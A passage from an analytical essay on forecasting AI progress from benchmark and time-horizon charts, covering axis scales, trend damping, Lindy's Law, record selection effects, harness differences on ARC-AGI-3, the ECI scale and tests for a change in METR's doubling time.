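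In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents a chart of actual American deaths up to April 18, 2020. Half saw a linear axis and half a logarithmic one. Respondents then forecast the total a week later. To estimate what forecast the data warranted, Romano and colleagues fitted a standard time-series model. It predicted 55,791 deaths, with a 95% interval from about 49,200 to 62,600, and the actual total was 54,256. Their regression coefficients imply that 41% of the linear group gave a forecast inside that interval, against 30% of the logarithmic group, whose forecasts were also higher. When asked which of two weeks had seen the larger increase in deaths, 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group.

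Training probably explains part of the difference. Hutzler and colleagues explained logarithmic axes to their participants beforehand, while Romano and colleagues gave theirs the kind of chart people were seeing in the news. The epidemics also differed. The invented ones were still growing by 22% a day or more on day 30, but American deaths rose by only 39% in the week respondents had to forecast, or just under 5% a day. Forecasts were higher with the logarithmic axis in both experiments, which improved accuracy when growth stayed close to exponential and reduced it when growth was already slowing.

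METR's chart usually has a logarithmic axis, so neither result applies directly to it. A reader who understands the axis and correctly expects the growth to continue should forecast fairly well from the chart. A reader who thinks equal steps up the axis represent equal numbers of hours may make almost any mistake.

Analysts also choose whether to draw a line through the data. In *The Effect of Smoothing on the Interpretation of Time Series Data*, Stein, Jacobson and Chevalier (2023) showed 999 people charts of COVID-19 cases as daily bars, as a line averaging the previous seven days, or as both. With the line, people were about 9 percentage points more likely to report that cases were trending up or down. But when they drew what would happen next, the line made no clear difference to how steep their drawings were, although it made the drawings slightly more alike. A line on a benchmark chart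 may therefore convince more readers that there is a trend without leading them to expect a steeper one. However, the study's lines stopped where the data stopped, while many AI trend lines extend into the future, which gives readers a forecast to copy.

### The argument applied to AI

In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025), Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, compares doubts about AI progress to early reactions to the COVID-19 pandemic. He recalls that in early 2020 many commentators treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility well after the growth in cases had made it predictable. He thinks people make the same error when they see an AI system make mistakes and conclude that it will never do the job, without asking how quickly the mistakes are becoming rarer. Extending METR's trend, he expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by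 mid-2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, but that estimate measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work unattended.

One weakness of the comparison is that nobody has an account of why time horizons double comparable to what epidemiologists know about why cases grow exponentially. Epidemiologists know that each infected person infects others, and they can estimate when the virus will run out of people to infect.

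Scott Alexander takes up that difficulty in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He accepts the common objection that every exponential trend must eventually level off into an S-curve, or sigmoid, but argues that this doesn't help anyone predict when. His examples are of forecasters who predicted a change too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to stabilize, and energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off year after year. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's data that predicted a slowdown, and the next model released exceeded their projection.

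Alexander chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. The growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s, and a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been far too high. Alexander himself gives another example of a trend that stopped, the airspeed record, which has stood since ramjet engines reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h.

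For someone who has no idea what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, and puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%. The calculation is:

chance of lasting at least another *t* years = age / (age + *t*) = 7 / (7 + 2) ≈ 78%

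The formula follows if we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. For the trend to end within two years, the seven years so far must be more than seven-ninths of its life, and the chance of that is two-ninths, or 22%. Under this assumption, the trend's total lifetime follows a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 1. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what assuming a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

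The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. With a shape parameter of 2, the chance that the trend ends within two years rises to 40%. The trend's age matters just as much. If the relevant trend is a faster one that began only two years ago, the chance that it ends within the next two is 50%. We also don't encounter trends at random moments, because people start arguing about a chart once it has become dramatic, which may be late in the trend's life.

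Even taken at face value, Lindy's Law supports some damping. If growth simply stops when the trend ends, the average amount of further growth to expect over the next *h* years is:

age × ln((age + *h*) / age)

For a seven-year-old trend, this is 1.76 years' worth of growth over the next two years and 4.9 years' worth over the next seven. An average forecast, measured in doublings, should be 12% below the extended trend line at two years and 31% below it at seven. A reader who wants the single most likely outcome at two years should still extend the line unchanged, because the trend has a 78% chance of lasting that long. Alexander's argument is therefore a good answer to people who are confident that the line is about to bend, but not to people who forecast a little below it.

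### When damping is right

Damping a trend, which means reducing it when projecting it forward, improves longer-range forecasts of ordinary business and economic data. Harvey and Reimers report that Gardner and McKenzie (1985) found this when they applied statistical forecasting methods to 1,001 real series, and a later comparison on 3,003 series confirmed it. Gardner and McKenzie also concluded that forecasters should damp more when a series is noisy, which people do without instruction. If the series in an experiment continue in a straight line forever, the experimenter will score damping as a mistake, even though it improves forecasts elsewhere.

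For a benchmark score there is a further reason, which is that it can't exceed 100%. One can write the earlier S-curve forecast for the benchmark that rose from 40% to 60% as a series of equal steps in log-odds, a scale with no ceiling:

log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

The gain from 40% to 60% was 0.81 on this scale, and in the table the score rises by another 0.81 every six months.

| | Straight line | Equal steps in log-odds | Gain in the log-odds forecast |
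|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60% | 60% | 20 points |
| In 6 months | 80% | 77% | 17 points |
| In 12 months | 100% | 88% | 11 points |
| In 18 months | 120% | 94% | 6 points |

A reader who sees a gain of 20 points and forecasts further gains of 17 and then 11 is damping the trend, and under this model those forecasts are exactly right. Equal steps in log-odds are a reasonable assumption because, in the simplest form of item response theory, the log-odds of solving a task equal the system's ability minus the task's difficulty. If ability rises steadily and the tasks are about equally hard, the log-odds rise steadily too. But if the remaining 40% of tasks are much harder than the rest, progress will be slower than in the table.

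Under the same model, damping the trend is a mistake when scores are low. A rise from 10% to 20% is also a step of 0.81, and two more such steps lead to 36% and then 56%, while a straight line gives 30% and 40%. A reader who damps the trend and expects perhaps 28% next will be too low, because the ceiling is still too far away to slow the score.

None of this applies to a time horizon, which has no maximum and therefore no odds to calculate. If the horizon goes from 40 to 60 minutes in six months, the natural counterpart to a forecast based on odds is to assume equal ratios, which gives 90 minutes after another six months and 135 after a year. A straight line gives 80 and 100, which makes it the lower forecast here, although it was the higher one for the bounded score. Growth may still slow because developers run short of money, computing power or data, but readers can't infer that from the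 axis.

### How both errors can occur

The experiments on damping and those in which people overreacted to the latest value can both be right, because the two errors can affect different parts of the same forecast. Readers may give the latest point too much weight when they judge the trend's current level, and still expect too shallow a slope from there.

Suppose that the true trend stands at 50 and rises by 6.2 per period, but the latest reading is 56 because of luck. (The 50 and 56 are invented.) A reader starts from 56 and expects a rise of 4.89 per period, as Harvey and Reimers' participants did for their steepest line when it was noisy. These forecasts are too high for the first four periods and too low from the fifth onward. A researcher would therefore report overreaction after asking only about the next period, but damping after asking about the tenth. More noise makes both errors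 worse because it produces luckier readings and makes people rely more on their idea of a normal slope.

Whether people react too much or too little also depends on how much the underlying situation changes. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, describes work by Kremer and colleagues in which people overreacted to recent observations in stable environments and underreacted in unstable ones. They seem to respond to the latest news without enough regard for how reliable such news usually is. In AI, that would mean reacting too strongly to one model's lucky result and too weakly to a new training method that raises the whole trend line.

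A single answer can also show both momentum and damping. In *Forecasting forecasts*, Hohle and Teigen (2015) told people that experts had raised or lowered the probability of a natural event, such as a landslide. In all five studies, people expected the experts' next revision to go the same way, so two forecasts were enough to suggest a trend. Hohle and Teigen note that in other research people have extended trends in the right direction, but somewhat less steeply than the trend itself. For the experts' forecasts, even a small extension is doubtful, because experts who expected to raise a probability next month should have raised it already. The same objection applies to readers who assume that AI forecasters who have brought a date forward will do so again.

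The shape of the line affects whether people expect too much or too little change. In Harvey and Reimers' first experiment, people underestimated future change in accelerating curves and overestimated it in curves that were leveling off. The same reader might therefore expect too much progress on a benchmark that is approaching its ceiling and too little growth in time horizons plotted in hours.

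Readers may still damp the trend when those horizons are plotted on a logarithmic axis, which turns the curve into a straight line. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months and readers draw the line 21% too shallow, as Harvey and Reimers' participants did. After two years the horizon will be almost 11 times as long as it is now, but those readers will expect it to be 6.5 times as long. Their forecast will be about 40% too low after two years and more than 60% too low after four.

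## The case that a benchmark line cannot be read like a poll

Each point on a benchmark chart measures a different product, whereas the charts in the experiments on momentum and damping tracked one electorate, one product's sales or one epidemic over time. A reader could therefore judge momentum and damping perfectly and still misread a benchmark chart, because its line moves for reasons that have no counterpart in a poll. Some of these reasons are matters of probability and apply to any contest, while the evidence on reporting, harnesses and the ECI comes from AI.

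### What a poll has and a benchmark lacks

Successive polls sample a fixed population, such as a country's electorate, so the change between two of them has two parts:

change in the polls = movement in the population + difference in sampling error

The pollster can estimate the likely sampling error from the sample sizes alone. For two samples of 1,000, it is about 2.2 points, as in the calculation for Barnfield's rising party. Real polls are messier because some people refuse to answer and two companies' methods can give persistently different results. But both companies are trying to measure the same electorate, and the election eventually shows how close they came.

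On a benchmark, the tasks are the sample. If a hundred programming problems stand in for all the similar problems the designers might have chosen, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049

The margin of error measures roughly how far the same model's score might move on another hundred problems of the same kind. It doesn't measure how the next model will score. The population of tasks is also vague. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe benchmark design as sampling in two stages. Designers draw questions from a range of tasks that they never define exactly, then give each question one of many possible wordings. Language models are sensitive to wording, so some of what looks like ability is a response to the phrasing.

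A benchmark does have one advantage over a poll, since every model attempts the same tasks. If the designers happened to choose easy tasks, all the scores rise together and the gap between two models changes much less. A pollster who interviewed the same thousand people every month would get a similar benefit.

The models on a benchmark line, however, aren't a random sample from a population of possible models. OpenAI, for example, will build its next model knowing how the last one scored, and will decide whether to release it. Forecasters usually want to know the best score that any released model will have reached by some date, which depends on how many models there are and who makes them.

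This also changes how much weight an old reading deserves. A party's earlier poll result is slightly outdated evidence about the same voters, whereas an older model's score is evidence about a different model and helps only by showing where new models usually land. Suppose the trend leads us to expect 60%, new models typically land about 5 points above or below the trend, and the standard error of a score is also 5 points. If a new model scores 70%, the best estimate of its true level is 65%, halfway between the two. If new models typically land 10 points from the trend, the best estimate is 68%. The argument that Barnfield's respondents overrated the rising party therefore applies less strongly to benchmarks, and hardly at all where models differ greatly from one another.

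### Records without progress

A line that tracks the record score can't fall, so it never shows a setback. It stays flat when a new model falls just short of the record, when it falls far short, and when nobody releases one, so readers can't judge from the line alone how uncertain the next step is.

The record also tends to rise when nothing is improving. Suppose each new system's score is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. The best score so far will still creep upward as more systems enter:

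| Entrants so far | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected number of records, counting the first entrant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

To derive the last column, suppose the industry is making no progress. The tenth entrant is then as likely as any of the other nine to be the best of the ten, so its chance of setting a record is 1/10. The expected number of records among ten entrants is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/10, or about 2.9. The first entrant's record is the starting point, so the chart would on average show about two steps up and none down.

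The scores could differ only by luck. If ten systems would all score 60% in the long run, but each measured score has a standard error of 5 points, the best of the ten will score about 68% on average. The best of a hundred will score about 73%. That lucky record stays on the chart, so the line shows a gain even though no system is better than the others. A later system with a true level of 66% is a real improvement, but it probably won't beat 68%, in which case the improvement won't appear on the line.

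The number of entrants can't explain much of the rise in AI scores. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap of 1.05 units, and the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. If the scores of models released at around the same time have a standard deviation of 0.2 units, going from 10 entrants to 100 would raise the expected best score by 0.19 units, or about four months of progress. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the increase would equal between eight and nine months of progress. For selection to produce the whole gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the field would have had to grow from 10 entrants to more than 30,000 with a standard deviation of 0.4, or to roughly 100 billion with a standard deviation of 0.2. Ho and colleagues had 179 models. Many of those models come from the same few companies and share methods, so they weren't independent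 draws, and the true effect is probably smaller than these estimates.

Selection also can't explain why a line has stayed straight for years, because each new entrant adds less to the record than the one before. It does matter over short periods. If the number of serious entrants doubles in a year, the record will rise somewhat faster than ability does.

### Who enters, when, and what they report

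The horizontal axis of a benchmark chart usually shows release dates, which developers choose. This matters most when several developers are close together. Ho and colleagues found the top ten models within about 0.2 units of each other, and inferred that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were within a year of one another, and more likely within a few months. The leading models were still close in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI that month, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes the lead changing hands again soon afterwards on a different index, compiled by the company Artificial Analysis.

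Suppose the developer with the strongest unreleased system holds it back for three months and nobody else beats the record in the meantime. At 0.55 units a year, the record line would fall 0.14 units behind, then catch up in a single jump when the system is released. Some readers would see a stall, and others would see momentum after the jump, even though research had continued at the same pace. Publishing a poll late doesn't create the same problem, because the results still show what voters thought on the day they answered.

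Developers also choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that they may pick the flattering ones, and says the ECI therefore also uses Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards, which report results whether they are good or bad. To measure the problem, Ho and colleagues estimated every model's capability separately from nine benchmarks created since 2024 for which at least one major developer had published a score, and from ten for which none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced gaps of that size fairly often (the average p-value was 0.22), so the difference could be due to chance.

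With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real effect, and a developer can train for a benchmark without publishing a score on it. But a constant bias does little harm to a forecast. If every model's score is 0.12 units too high, the slope doesn't change. The slope is wrong only if developers are getting better at choosing or inflating their scores over time, which this test doesn't measure.

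The line also depends on which results its compilers include. Where Ho and colleagues had several results for one model under different settings, they kept the highest, so the more often people test a model, the higher its recorded score tends to be. They also left out systems heavily tuned for a single benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current ECI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. This is sensible because scores near the ends of the scale carry little information. But the rule would exclude a new model that scored above 90% on nearly every existing benchmark until harder ones were available, and readers of a record line care most about such models.

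### One model, two scores

Testing conditions can matter more than any of this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a system has to explore each game to work out the goal and how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published two headline scores for Astra on the same day in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores as 62.7% and 99.9%, obtained on the same games with different harnesses.

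With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It kept Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations instead of losing them. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before acting:

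| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the harness made a large difference at every level, including 80 points at low effort. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly affected the score. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, with the 99.9% run at about $18,800 and the 62.7% run at about $26,100.

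OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness of the time. That harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3%.

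A reader who compares scores from different harnesses will see far more progress than there was. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the official leaderboard, an apparent gain of 92 points. When both models used the Standard harness, the gain was 55 points, still very large. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure in its opening summary.

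The benchmark's scoring rule makes the line steeper as well. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a system's score on each level is the square of its efficiency compared with a person's:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A system that needs ten times as many actions as the person earns 1% rather than 10%. Halving the number of actions quadruples the score, up to the cap. Cutting actions from three times the human number to 1.2 times raises the score from 11% to 69%, so a steep climb on this benchmark may reflect an ordinary improvement in efficiency.

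Which harness is better depends on what the score is for. OpenAI argues that its settings match how people use its models in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, so they are better for predicting what customers will get. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers on equal terms. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. That exclusion makes sense because, with a harness built by hand for one of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

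Chollet concedes that letting each developer use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he thinks this is acceptable if the settings and costs are public. As a result, forecasters can't yet treat "the best score on ARC-AGI-3" as a single number. A prediction made in August 2026 that a system would pass 90% by the end of September came true with one harness but not with the other.

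### What a forecast has to include

A poll forecast needs a model of how opinion will move before election day, plus an allowance for error in the polls. A forecast of a record needs considerably more. On a scale where ability and the other influences simply add up, the record at date *T* is:

R(T) = the largest value of [ μ(tᵢ) + dᵢ + hᵢ + eᵢ ] among all systems *i* released by *T*

Here *tᵢ* is the system's release date, μ(*tᵢ*) is the average ability of systems released around then, *dᵢ* is how far the system is above or below that average, *hᵢ* is the effect of the harness and other test conditions, and *eᵢ* is luck. So the forecaster has to predict how average ability will grow, how many systems will enter and when, how much they will differ, and how people will test them.

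Unlike extra polls, which make the polling average more precise without making it higher, extra entrants raise a benchmark's record. Extra tasks can't solve the harness problem, as Jo and Wilson's analysis shows. They treat the effects of settings and context as systematic shifts in the score, separate from random error. A longer benchmark averages out the random error, but a harness that lowers performance on every task lowers the average by just as much on a thousand tasks as on ten.

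A change in the number of systems released each year can make progress appear to speed up or slow down. In an invented example, average ability rises by 0.50 units every year, and systems released in the same year have a standard deviation of 0.2. There are 10 entrants in the first year, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. The expected record rises by 0.57 units from the first year to the second, but by only 0.43 from the second to the third. Readers of the record line would see progress speed up and then slow down, even though the average system improved at the same rate throughout. A change of harness could easily produce a bigger swing.

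### Putting different models on one scale

The best reply to the objection comes from educational testing, where the test takers also differ from year to year. Exam boards compare students who sat different papers, and no one concludes that the comparison is meaningless because the students are different people. They use item response theory, and Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to whole benchmarks in their "Rosetta Stone" method, which Epoch AI developed into the ECI. The equation is:

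score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

*C_m* is the capability of model *m*, *D_b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α_b* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

The slope turns out to be important for anyone reading a single benchmark. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and the original ARC-AGI:

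| ECI of the model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A ten-point improvement on the joint capability scale adds 20 points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Progress would look more than twice as fast to a reader who saw only the ARC-AGI line as to one who saw only the WeirdML line. Apparent momentum on a single benchmark therefore depends partly on the benchmark, and the joint scale removes that effect.

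When a model has taken two benchmarks, its scores help place both on the same scale. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 50% on the first and 27% on the second. The second benchmark is then about one unit harder. If model B takes only the second and scores 50%, its capability is about one unit above A's, and the equation predicts that it would score 73% on the first. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing.

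Scores alone don't determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and every difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current ECI instead makes the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes have a geometric mean of 1, then rescales the result to fit its two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. These choices change the numbers but not which of two gaps is larger.

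The method uses no release dates, so the steady rise of the best models over time is a finding rather than an assumption. Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast by fitting a straight line to the best models' capabilities as of the start of September 2024, extending it for a year, and comparing it with what happened. The forecast was slightly too low, probably because developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose the worst cutoff for the forecast, just before reasoning models arrived.

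The forecast was for the best available models and didn't model entrants or harnesses, yet it wasn't far off, which is encouraging for people who extend trend lines. But it is only one forecast over one year, and it missed because of a change in method, which a trend line can't show in advance.

There is also evidence that ability estimates carry over between benchmarks. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, fitted a similar equation to 6,612 checkpoints (saved versions of language models) and found that abilities estimated on one benchmark predicted scores on others with the same aim. The setting favored this result, because they used the probabilities that the models assigned to the correct answers, without an elaborate harness.

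### Limits of the common scale

The method uses each benchmark's overall score, not answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would count nearly twice as much, even though the models hadn't changed. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data can't show how far the models are from succeeding, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably makes such benchmarks look harder than they are.

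A single number also can't fully describe a model's capability. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Someone who used the overall ECI to forecast the market for programmers would be following the wrong model. How well a single number works depends on the subject. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models on eight safety benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Those benchmarks measure refusals and truthfulness, where doing well on one can mean doing badly on another. Scores on capability tests are much more closely correlated, so the ECI summarizes them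 better, though it doesn't suit every use.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also warn that estimates can be unstable with fewer than 200 models, whereas datasets from human exams often include thousands of people. They fitted the equation separately to two halves of their models and looked at the 25 questions that seemed best at telling models apart in the first half. On one benchmark, those questions kept only 28% of their apparent power in the second half. Adding statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward ordinary values raised this to 68%. The ECI uses similar assumptions for its slopes.

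Because Epoch AI estimates everything jointly, new data can change the scores of old models. Fable 5.1 had 164 points in Jaeho Lee's article and 166 in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23, 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 came out about 14 months apart and differ by 20 points, so at that rate two points is roughly six weeks of progress. Changes in method can also move scores. Epoch AI has switched to a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each score. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty as a reason. A forecaster checking a prediction about the ECI should therefore save the whole chart, because comparing a new model's score from this month's chart with an older model's score from last month's mixes progress with revision.

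The harness still affects the capability estimates, because the equation has no separate term for test conditions. If a developer's models get better harnesses on most benchmarks, their estimated capability will be higher. Combining about 40 benchmarks reduces the effect of a quirk like the one in ARC-AGI-3, but a general improvement in harnesses would still look like an improvement in models. That is fine for some readers, because users also benefit from better harnesses.

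### How much of the objection survives

Shared benchmarks make it possible to compare different models over time, so the claim that they can't be compared is wrong, or at least much too strong. The resulting scale predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the equation explains about 81% of the variation on average. The rise in capability is also far too large for a growing number of entrants to have caused it.

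The objection is a good reason not to borrow a poll's margin of error, though. The interval around a model's score covers only uncertainty about how that model performs on similar tasks. It doesn't include the chance that the next model uses a new training method, that a developer delays a release, or that the testers change the harness, and these may matter more. A forecast that extends the line and includes only measurement error will be too confident, even if its central estimate is reasonable. The objection is also a good reason not to read much into one new record on one benchmark, since luck, timing and test conditions could account for most of the gain.

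The objection that a benchmark line shows only the winners is weaker than it seems, because the best available AI system may be exactly what the reader wants to forecast. Picking out the highest of ten poll readings would be cheating, since a poll's reader wants to know what the whole electorate thinks. But a security agency worried about attackers needs to know about the most capable system they can get, and ten mediocre models released in the same month don't make that system less capable. If older systems stay available, a line that never falls is also accurate, except where a record was partly luck.

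A company tied to one supplier will find a chart of only that supplier's models, including the disappointing ones, more useful than a record line. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 Google's Gemini was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Google's customers had been further behind the best system in the months between, and a record line would not have shown them that.

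## Whether the recent steepening is more than the data can show

People who say AI has momentum often mean that a trend line has become steeper, a stronger claim than that it is rising. On METR's logarithmic chart, a steeper line means that exponential growth has sped up. The main evidence dates from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated time horizons on a larger set of tasks and reported doubling times for three periods.

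The choice of period matters a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and a year later the trend gives:

12 hours × 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks (95% interval) | Doubling time, enlarged set (95% interval) | Horizon in February 2027, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days | 43 hours |
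| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) | 83 hours |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 209 hours |

The fastest and slowest projections differ by a factor of almost 5 after one year and 23 after two years. The interval for the middle period alone runs from 58 to 128 hours. METR gave no interval for the 88.6-day doubling time.

The three measurements aren't independent, because every row includes models from 2024 and 2025. The figure since 2019 therefore already includes some of the speed-up. It also uses the old estimates for three models released before 2023, which METR didn't retest.

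The table also shows how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks. After METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. For models since 2023, the interval excludes the long-run doubling time of 196 days on the enlarged set but includes it on the original tasks, so the original tasks alone wouldn't establish a speed-up. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Using the original tasks and the period since 2024 gives a projection of about 120 hours for February 2027 instead of 209.

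The projections also combine January doubling times from METR's old method with a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 from its corrected one. METR (2026) announced in March that it had fixed a mistake in how it fitted each model's success curve. The old method penalized steep curves, which made all of them too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The fix lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

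The mismatch probably makes little difference. Lowering the latest point by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, while a doubling time of 88.6 days implies more than eight doublings in two years. Poleg, whose chart uses METR's results up to April 2026, reports METR's fitted doubling times as about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The correction and the newer models together barely changed either figure.

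### How to test for a change of slope

A line fitted to a few noisy points can look steep by chance. The standard error of its slope is:

standard error = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here *s* is the typical distance of a point from the line, *tᵢ* is a model's release date and *t̄* is the average release date. Because the formula squares each release date's distance from the average, the earliest and latest models have the most influence on the estimated slope. An analyst who looks only at a recent period has fewer points and loses the earliest ones, which are among the most informative.

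METR's intervals have usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction, which is one doubling either way and corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling. Suppose that points scatter around the trend by that much, that four record-setting models come out each year at even intervals, and that an analyst's fitted line gives a doubling time of 131 days. The uncertainty would be:

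| Period covered | Models | Standard error, doublings a year | 95% interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12 | 0.15 | 117 to 149 days |
| 2 years | 8 | 0.27 | 106 to 171 days |
| 1 year | 4 | 0.67 | 64 days to no growth at all |

A single year of such data can't distinguish rapid growth from none. The table may slightly overstate the uncertainty, because all the models attempt the same tasks and an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change the slope. METR, on the other hand, calculates its own intervals by resampling tasks and attempts. This shows how much the doubling time might change with different tasks, but it doesn't account for chance in which models companies released and when.

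To test whether a trend has changed pace, an analyst can compare a straight line with a broken one:

straight: log₂(horizon) = a + b·t

broken: log₂(horizon) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − k)

The line bends at date *k*, and *c* is the change in slope. The broken line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because the two are identical when *c* is zero. The improvement in fit therefore has to be larger than the extra flexibility would produce by chance. The Bayesian information criterion, a common way to compare models, penalizes a model for each additional number it estimates from the data. By this criterion, with the 11 record-setting models in METR's enlarged set, a broken line has to reduce the total squared error by about 20% if the analyst fixed the date of the bend in advance, and by about 35% if the analyst chose it after looking at the chart.

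The extra penalty is needed because a noisy straight trend usually has a stretch that looks like a bend. An analyst who tried ten dates, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, would get at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Neighboring dates share most of their data, so the true rate is lower, but still well above 5%. The safest check is to simulate thousands of straight trends with the same release dates and scatter, pick the best-looking bend in each, and count how often it is at least as large as the one in the actual data.

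METR raised the possibility of a 2024 speed-up when it first published the chart in March 2025, so later models provide a fairer test of that claim. The newest leading model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 60 minutes on the enlarged set. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, a doubling every 113 days. The long-run trend would have predicted about 157 minutes, which is just below METR's interval of 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5.

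The comparison is less decisive than it looks because the starting value of 60 minutes is uncertain, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. If the errors in the starting and final values are independent, the gap between the actual growth and the long-run trend is only about 1.5 standard errors. The models in between make chance a less likely explanation. OpenAI's o3 reached 121 minutes when the trend implied 72, and GPT-5 reached 214 when it implied 107. But all three comparisons start from the same uncertain 60 minutes, so they aren't independent confirmations.

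### How fragile the latest points are

The latest points have the most influence on a recent slope, and they are the least certain. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours, so the estimate for a model that solves most of the long ones depends heavily on how the data are analyzed.

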